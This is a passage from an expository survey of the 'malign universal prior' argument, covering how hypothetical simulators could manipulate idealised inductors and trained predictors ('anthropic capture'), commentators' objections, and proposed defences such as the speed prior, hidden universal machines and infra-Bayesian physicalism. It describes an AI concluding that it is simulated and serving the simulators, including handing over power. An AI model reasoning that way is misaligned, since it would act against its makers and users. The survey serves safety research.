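His oracle already knows that it is a predictor and that an important decision depends on it. It suspects a simulation because it has made this update, which a standard inductor can't make. Wyeth attributes the inductor's weakness to the missing update. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different manipulators. The update helps against agents whose advantage comes from the many bits that the intended model needs to locate a camera, but not against simulators who reproduce the predictor's own situation many times.

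Matolcsi's argument uses the universal prior only if the universe is infinite. There are then infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so the oracle can't compare their numbers and needs a rule for weighting them. The universal prior gives a moment more weight if its world and its place in that world have short descriptions. In the original argument, the simulators live in a simple world and may run just one simulation at an easily described place, while in Matolcsi's they live in a large world and run many. He thinks the arguments are otherwise the same, so he considers it basically irrelevant whether life can arise in a tiny Turing machine or whether its inhabitants can control a simple output channel. If they can't, simulators in universes like ours could run many simulations instead.

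If he is right, a designer can't avoid manipulation just by choosing a language that makes the simulators' world complicated. Knowing the language would still help simulators facing a predictor based on a universal prior, but they wouldn't need to know it if they had enough computing power.

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, adds a rough numerical argument. He thinks humanity lives in a "crucial millennium" in which a species either spreads to many planets or dies out. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a spacefaring civilisation uses a billionth of its resources to simulate minds that believe they live at such a time. The expected share of resources going to these simulations is then $10^{-18}$, which Matolcsi thinks would still vastly outweigh the real cases. A comparison with sunlight makes this more plausible. Earth receives about half a billionth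 of the Sun's light, and a thousand years is about a ten-millionth of the Sun's lifetime, so the sunlight reaching Earth in that period is about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ of the Sun's lifetime output. Very little of that light powers thought, and most planets have no life. The step from resources to probability is weaker, because it assumes that a mind's weight depends on the energy used to run it.

Matolcsi concludes that every formal prior he can think of is open to this kind of manipulation. He would rather ask what to do than how likely he is to be in a simulation, and he illustrates the difference with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. If she bets money on heads at every waking, she breaks even at odds that imply a probability of one third,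 because tails makes her lose twice. If the prize is a piece of chocolate and she thinks eating an identical piece twice is no better than eating it once, the implied probability is about 38 per cent. The coin and her evidence are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what she values.

### Objections to the generalisation

Several readers thought Matolcsi's oracle was badly designed. One pointed out that it predicts well in simulated worlds and terribly in the only world its makers care about, and doubted that the universal prior has the same flaw. Another would build an oracle to give its makers accurate answers in the real universe, regardless of how well it does in simulations. This aim is sensible, but it amounts to weighting the real case heavily, and the designer still has to specify which cases are real without relying on observations that simulators can copy.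 Another suggestion was that the oracle should look only for the program that generated its past experiences, but a standard inductor already does this, and Christiano's original argument applies to it.

Others doubted that the oracle could infer what the simulators want. Almost any goal gives a civilisation a reason to acquire computing power, so running simulations reveals little about its values. The simulators might even be future humans who had won the war and were trying to counter the aliens' influence. Matolcsi concedes that his claim about the aliens' values is speculative, but he thinks a superintelligence could learn something about the distribution of simulators' values, perhaps by running simulations of its own, and that any information is enough. A slight imbalance in those values would settle which way the simulators push on balance, but the prediction would stay close to even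 odds, as it does with evenly matched rivals. That would make it useless to the humans without letting the aliens win.

One commenter raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that expected values need a prior too. People have to decide how much weight each world gets before they can say that a decision matters more in the real world than in a simulation. Matolcsi answered that expected values are still harder to manipulate, because an agent has little reason to care what happens in a tiny simulation. If simulators offer something valuable in their own world, he would consider it a fair deal and want it to influence him.

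In the invented example, the real inductor started with the same weight as each simulated one. If each simulation instead takes 20 fewer bits to specify, a universal prior gives it about a million times the weight of the real case. This cancels the real decision's millionfold importance, and the real case's share falls back to about 0.1 per cent. Simulators may not need a universal prior, but one that favours their world makes them much harder to outweigh. Users who don't believe that simple worlds matter a million times more would then be giving up their own world for something they value much less.

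A commenter on Wyeth's post calls this a scam, because if a prior gives a world even a few orders of magnitude too much weight, that world's inhabitants can persuade the user to give up most of a universe for a small share of theirs. Wyeth replies that experience should correct the mistake, since the user will stop believing in the simulators when the promised rewards don't arrive. He grants that threats could stay credible for longer, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The commenter answers that the simulators might ask for something irreversible, such as handing over all power, before any reward is due, so the user would learn the truth too late.

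The discussion under Matolcsi's 2026 post also gives a reason to doubt that the two arguments are the same. His simulators recreate the predictor, but Christiano's agents only have to put the right bits where a short program will read them. Matolcsi argues there that even a manipulated prediction comes from a program that describes a world and points to the observer in it, since someone simulated on the aliens' computer lives in the aliens' world. A commenter responds with an example in which aliens build giant antimatter statues that record someone's predicted observations. The shortest program for those observations might read them from the statues, where there is no simulated observer. The example suggests that an inductor may follow the aliens' bits even if nobody has simulated its user, so counting simulated users doesn't measure the danger to a standard inductor.

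*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the same concern to trained predictors such as large language models, under the name "anthropic capture". If a model treats its training data as the output of a particular physical process, it should predict only what that process would record. But a model that weighs every possible source of the data might infer that they come from a simulation, and then predict what the simulators would do. Careful prompting can't rule this out, because simulators could reproduce anything the prompt describes, and an improbable prompt may itself count as evidence of a simulation. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and the later posts by Wyeth and Matolcsi don't test it on a trained model either. Matolcsi doubts that it will matter in practice in the near future.

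## Changing the prior or the predictor to limit manipulation

The odds in favour of the simulated agents are $2^{I-M}$, where $M$ is the number of bits the agents need and $I$ is the number of bits it takes to describe our world and find the camera in it. A designer can therefore try to increase $M$ or reduce $I$. Penalising slow programs and concealing the choice of universal machine would increase $M$. Giving the predictor a better account of its own place in the world would reduce $I$.

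### Penalising slow programs

The universal prior ignores running time, so the agents can evolve for billions of years and simulate other worlds without losing weight. The speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, charges for time as well as length. In the version that *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes, a program $p$ that runs for $t(p)$ steps costs

$$\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)$$

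bits, so each doubling of the running time halves its weight. In the earlier comparison, this puts the 200-bit program that takes a trillion years about 64 bits behind the 201-bit program that finishes in a second.

The penalty lowers the prior weight of the agents' world, because the agents have to evolve, gain control of their surroundings, learn their physics and study the people who use predictors before they can write anything useful. They also lose a convenient way to choose a starting time, because reaching step $10^{100}$ adds at least 332 bits.

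The intended model is slow too. If it updates every Planck volume of the observable universe once per unit of Planck time, it makes about $10^{247}$ updates before anyone builds a camera, by figures from one of Steiner's readers, which adds a penalty of about 820 bits. The speed prior changes the odds between the agents' program and the intended model only through the ratio of their running times. If the agents were 250 bits ahead before the penalty, their program would have to run about $10^{75}$ times as long as the intended model to lose that lead. If the agents lived in a small, fast world and worked out the camera's data by shortcuts, their program might even run for less time than the intended model, and the speed prior would then increase their lead. Xu allows that a universe with very fast agents might still dominate.

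Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program can contain a slow one. Suppose a program classifies images by searching for a neural network and then running the network it finds. Finding a faster network could add more time to the search than it saves when the network runs. The fastest program overall may therefore use a network that does more computation than the task needs, and the extra computation could serve some other goal.

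A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposes excluding slow programs by using an inductor that gives equal weight to every program of exactly $N$ bits that runs for at most $T$ steps. Simple predictors still have an advantage, because a predictor that needs only $K$ bits appears in about $2^{N-K}$ versions with different padding. The inductor's total error exceeds that of any such predictor within the limits by at most about $K$ bits, much as in ordinary Solomonoff induction.

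Another commenter objected that computing our universe takes so long that a time limit would normally exclude it as a hypothesis. The inductor would then succeed only by searching a huge space of programs for one that worked, and that program might be another general inductor with its own goals. The proposal's defender replied that science mostly uses approximations that take little computation anyway, and that an inductor that has to work out the right program is rarely the shortest way to write it. The critic answered that even a moderately complex world can easily need a longer description than an inductor does.

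The error bound doesn't rule out manipulation, because a program with goals could make its few wrong predictions when important decisions depend on them. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bound would exclude such programs. The defender also warned that the bound doesn't apply to a real computer if the programs can interfere with the hardware that runs them.

### Concealing the universal machine

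Xu suggests letting very precise historical data determine which universal machine the inductor uses. For example, a designer might list $2^{25}$ machines and use 25 bits from old weather records to pick one. Agents whose world is simple on a machine $V$ would still know they should target users of $V$, but they couldn't tell which users had ended up with $V$ without working out each user's history. If they treated all users alike, only one in $2^{25}$ of their targets would use $V$, so choosing a sequence would take 25 more bits than with the language update.

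Xu estimates that the language update saves the agents 20 to 30 bits. Removing this saving would make little difference if they were hundreds of bits ahead of the intended model. Removing it could matter more when the agents compete with a direct program, because knowing the inductor's language is one of their few advantages there.

The method assumes that the agents can't simulate precise history, which Xu notes might not be true in every universe. Agents who can match a camera's record have already reconstructed much of the world around it, so the choice of machine must depend on details that are harder to recover than the record. A commenter on Wyeth's post asks whether a civilisation in our own world's future could reuse the records of what we fed to the predictor, in which case it might not have to simulate anything. It could presumably look up the machine as well. That civilisation's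 world is the same as the intended model's, so no choice of machine would make one more complicated than the other. The civilisation's advantage would be an output channel that takes fewer bits to describe than our camera.

Xu also assumes that civilisations in different universes can't coordinate. He hopes that without coordination, no civilisation would care enough about the decision to try to influence it. But civilisations that are simple on different machines could agree to act for one another, so that some member of the group would have high weight whichever machine the user drew. This gives them a reason to act, but they still wouldn't know who drew which machine, so it doesn't restore the 25 bits.

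### Kosoy's diagnosis

In a review posted under Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the universal prior's odd notion of simplicity isn't the real problem. She expects the same attack to threaten any sufficiently powerful Cartesian AI, meaning one whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations and actions.

She illustrates this with a being of godlike intelligence that wakes without memories in a chalk circle, summoned by seven wizards to save their world. It soon understands the world's laws, which are simple and show no sign of a simulation. But the laws don't explain why it is the summoned being rather than a wizard, a milkmaid or a patch of sea. So it studies which civilisations tend to arise in simple universes and what they want, a subject Kosoy calls metacosmology. It finds that many of them would want to simulate exactly its point of view. This explains its position so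 well that it decides the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them.

Kosoy doesn't expect a penalty on running time to remove the danger, because the being can't simulate those universes in detail and only estimates what their civilisations are like on the whole. In her view, the attack needs a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power for metacosmology, and Cartesian hypotheses. She argues that every powerful agent needs the preference for simplicity, and that a defence that relies on the AI being too weak for metacosmology will fail as AI improves. So she would give up the Cartesian viewpoint.

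According to *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), a Cartesian hypothesis needs bridge rules, which locate the agent in the universe and translate the universe's state into the agent's observations. It needs them because the laws of physics describe things like quantum fields and don't directly describe the pixels of a camera. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits than the laws of physics. The agents' program also needs a bridge rule, its output channel, but the agents can choose a short one. In an interview that Filan published, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy suggests that the difference might be a hundred bits, which would make the simulation hypothesis $2^{100}$ times as likely as the true hypothesis.

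Kosoy and Appel argue that learning soon eliminates hypotheses that predict badly, but not a manipulative one that predicts well. If that hypothesis is 500 bits ahead of the truth, the data that would distinguish them may arrive slowly, even though the bound on an inductor's errors suggests that a few hundred bits are not much to learn.

Bridge rules cause problems even without simulators. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian AI could take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of physics changes whenever this happens, because "all pixels are black" is a very short description of its observations. Specifying the same event in terms of physics would take a great many bits, since it is an arrangement of cloth and glass, and a physicist would not expect the laws to depend on it.

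A commenter under Kosoy's review suggested a simpler safeguard. People seldom act on obscure arguments that conflict with their more concrete motives, so an AI could look for plans that seem good in every respect and stop for human guidance when it found a conflict. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every tiny conflict would never do anything. But if it ignored small doubts, it would accept the manipulative hypothesis, which is so much more likely by Cartesian standards that the truth would count as a small doubt. So the safeguard works only if the AI doesn't already trust the wrong hypothesis.

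### Finding oneself without a bridge rule

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy and Appel's attempt to avoid separate bridge rules. Its hypotheses describe the universe from no particular point of view, and the agent looks for places where the universe runs the agent's source code.

Let $\Phi$ be the set of possible histories of the physical world, and let $\Gamma$ be a set of lists, each giving an output for every program. For a program that multiplies 7 by 9, one list might give 63 and another 42. Only one list is right, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which. A hypothesis is a joint belief about $\Phi$ and $\Gamma$, so it can include the claim that a calculator's screen will show whatever the correct list gives for 7 times 9.

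The bridge transform then determines which programs the physical world runs. It attaches to each history a set $\alpha \subseteq \Gamma$ of the lists consistent with that history. The world has run a program when every list in $\alpha$ gives the same output for it, which means, informally, that the world would have looked different had the program printed something else.

The agent's source code is a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent first supposes that its program, given a red room as input, would raise the left hand, and then that it would raise the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world runs the program with that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.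 The same test works for every hypothesis, so no hypothesis has to specify where a particular camera is. This should remove most of the bits the intended model uses to locate the camera.

"Infra-Bayesian" reasoning doesn't require a complete description of the world, which no agent inside the world could hold. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. Kosoy says an ordinary Bayesian version wouldn't work, because the bridge transform would then treat almost every program as always running. An agent can sensibly ask what depends on a program's output only if it is uncertain what that output will be.

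The theory also limits what simulators can gain by running the agent many times. Kosoy argues that the number of copies isn't well defined. If a computer running a program calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, it is unclear whether it runs one copy or two, so her theory considers only whether the universe runs the program with a given input. The aliens who tried to outnumber a naturalised inductor would therefore gain nothing from extra copies with the same history. But they could still run the program with false observations after an important decision. Under the hypothesis, both the true and the false continuation would then occur, and the agent would have to consider the effects of its choice in each.

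Kosoy and Appel add a rule about memories, under which an agent takes responsibility for its choice after a given history only if the universe has also run its program on every earlier part of that history. Matolcsi's simulators save resources by simulating only a pivotal moment, so this rule should stop their simulations from affecting the agent's choice unless they simulate the agent from its beginning.

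Defining an agent's goals in terms of paperclips could bring bridge rules back, because the agent would need a translation from fundamental physics to paperclips. Simulators can exploit that translation as they could exploit the one for cameras. Kosoy and Appel therefore define goals in terms of which programs run and what they print. Under this definition, an agent that wants paperclips wants the universe to run computations that describe a world full of them. It values a simulated paperclip as much as a real one, so it couldn't refuse a simulator's reward on the grounds that it was only simulated.

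The original theory also has a monotonicity principle, which Kosoy considers its most serious flaw. Under this principle, running an additional program can never make things worse. The agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, since a finer description of the universe might show that it is, and it always plans for the worst case. So it can't try to prevent a program from running, even one that amounts to a person suffering, and it has to regard the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 follow-up, removes this restriction with a more conservative bridge transform. It starts from the beliefs that treat as few programs as possible as running, so a hypothesis can now imply that some programs are not running. A drawback of the new transform is that ruling out possibilities in the original belief can introduce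 new ones into the result.

Nobody has proved that a physicalist agent resists manipulation. Kosoy conjectures that agents in the same universe who share a physicalist prior would come to agree, as ordinary Bayesians with a common prior should under Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. On her account, manipulation is a failure of agreement, because the AI concludes that it is in a simulation while people who have seen the same evidence from elsewhere do not. The conjecture would have to cover agents whose advantage doesn't come from bridge rules. For example, if a world takes 50 fewer bits to describe than ours, and its inhabitants run the AI's program on our data from the beginning, a prior that favours simple worlds still seems to give that world more weight.

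The theory also lacks regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. The follow-up calls the missing theory of learning the biggest remaining hole. Kosoy says some Cartesian agents might discover physicalist hypotheses if they have a computer that can run a short version of their own code. AIXI can't do this unaided, because it is uncomputable and so has no finite source code to look for. She says this question is still somewhat confusing.

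### Predictors that expect to be part of the world

Kosoy and other researchers at a conference persuaded Wyeth that simulators may be able to manipulate an inductor that doesn't expect to be running on a computer. Wyeth compares the inductor's reasoning to an argument for God. A person who thinks minds are separate from matter may be surprised to be a conscious being rather than a rock, and infer that a conscious creator must have wanted them to exist.

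Wyeth still doubts that the opportunity for manipulation is large. He reduces the question to whether the laws of physics in the simulators' world take more bits to specify than a pointer to our predictor. The simulators save bits on the pointer because they target only decision-makers, which rules out dust clouds and the insides of stars. But he argues that if their laws reliably produce intelligent life, those laws also provide a short way to define intelligence. A rival hypothesis could use that definition to locate us, so the pointer can't take many more bits than the simulators' physics. This argument limits the simulators' advantage only if a short rule can extract a usable definition of intelligence from a world that contains it. The rival hypothesis also has to single out one predictor among everything intelligent beings have built.

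Wyeth lists further conditions for a successful attack. The simulators' world must be simple but produce life without a built-in definition of intelligence, since a program with that definition could use it to find us directly. Life probably has to appear early, because a late moment may take many bits to specify, although some very late moments have short descriptions. The simulators must also have plenty of computing power and care about influencing other worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Our own universe must be computable, and preferably simple. Even if all these conditions hold, he expects the simulators to have no drastic advantage at first and their weight to fall over time. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

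One reply was that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with every possible observation, so a predictor that accepted the hypothesis could learn nothing about what the simulators want. Wyeth answered that if one simple world dominates, the inductor will in effect predict that world's values. Even if there are many such worlds, their values may have enough in common to push predictions in the same direction. Another commenter came to doubt that real systems would have the problem, because the first superintelligent AIs will probably reason with a mixture of rules of thumb, as people do, rather than with a fixed prior. On this view, they would commit to a formal theory only after studying problems like this one. This is reassuring only if the AIs can still revise their reasoning until then.

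*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a formal theory of agents that model themselves as part of their world. AIXI predicts what it will observe after each possible action but treats its own choices as coming from outside the world. The agents in this theory also predict their own actions. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, everything around it, and any other agents trying to predict it.

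The difficulty is making sure the hypotheses include the true universe. Suppose two agents predict each other and the first lacks a correct hypothesis about the second. Adding one changes the first agent's beliefs, which may change its behaviour. The second agent then needs a new hypothesis about the first, which may change the second agent's behaviour too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, can escape this loop. Its hypotheses include all computable universes, and it can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. They also prove that agents whose hypotheses include the true universe come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs.

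These theorems concern self-prediction and cooperation, and don't directly defend against manipulation. The new agents' hypotheses still give probabilities for the agents' own observations and actions, so the intended model still appears to need bridge rules. The prior also still gives more weight to short programs. The agents' predictions converge on what happens, but as with Solomonoff induction, convergence allows rare, serious errors. It also doesn't expose false threats about actions an agent never takes.

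Some of the results might even help the simulated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always implies some statistical dependence between an agent's policy and its environment, because universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Manipulators who can't causally affect the user need such a link, although the theorem doesn't show that it is strong enough to make manipulation worthwhile. Consistent mutual prediction would also let them avoid an infinite regress of simulations inside simulations. But Putnam's argument implies that an inductor that covers every computable universe can't be computable, so agents in a computable world would have to use an approximation.
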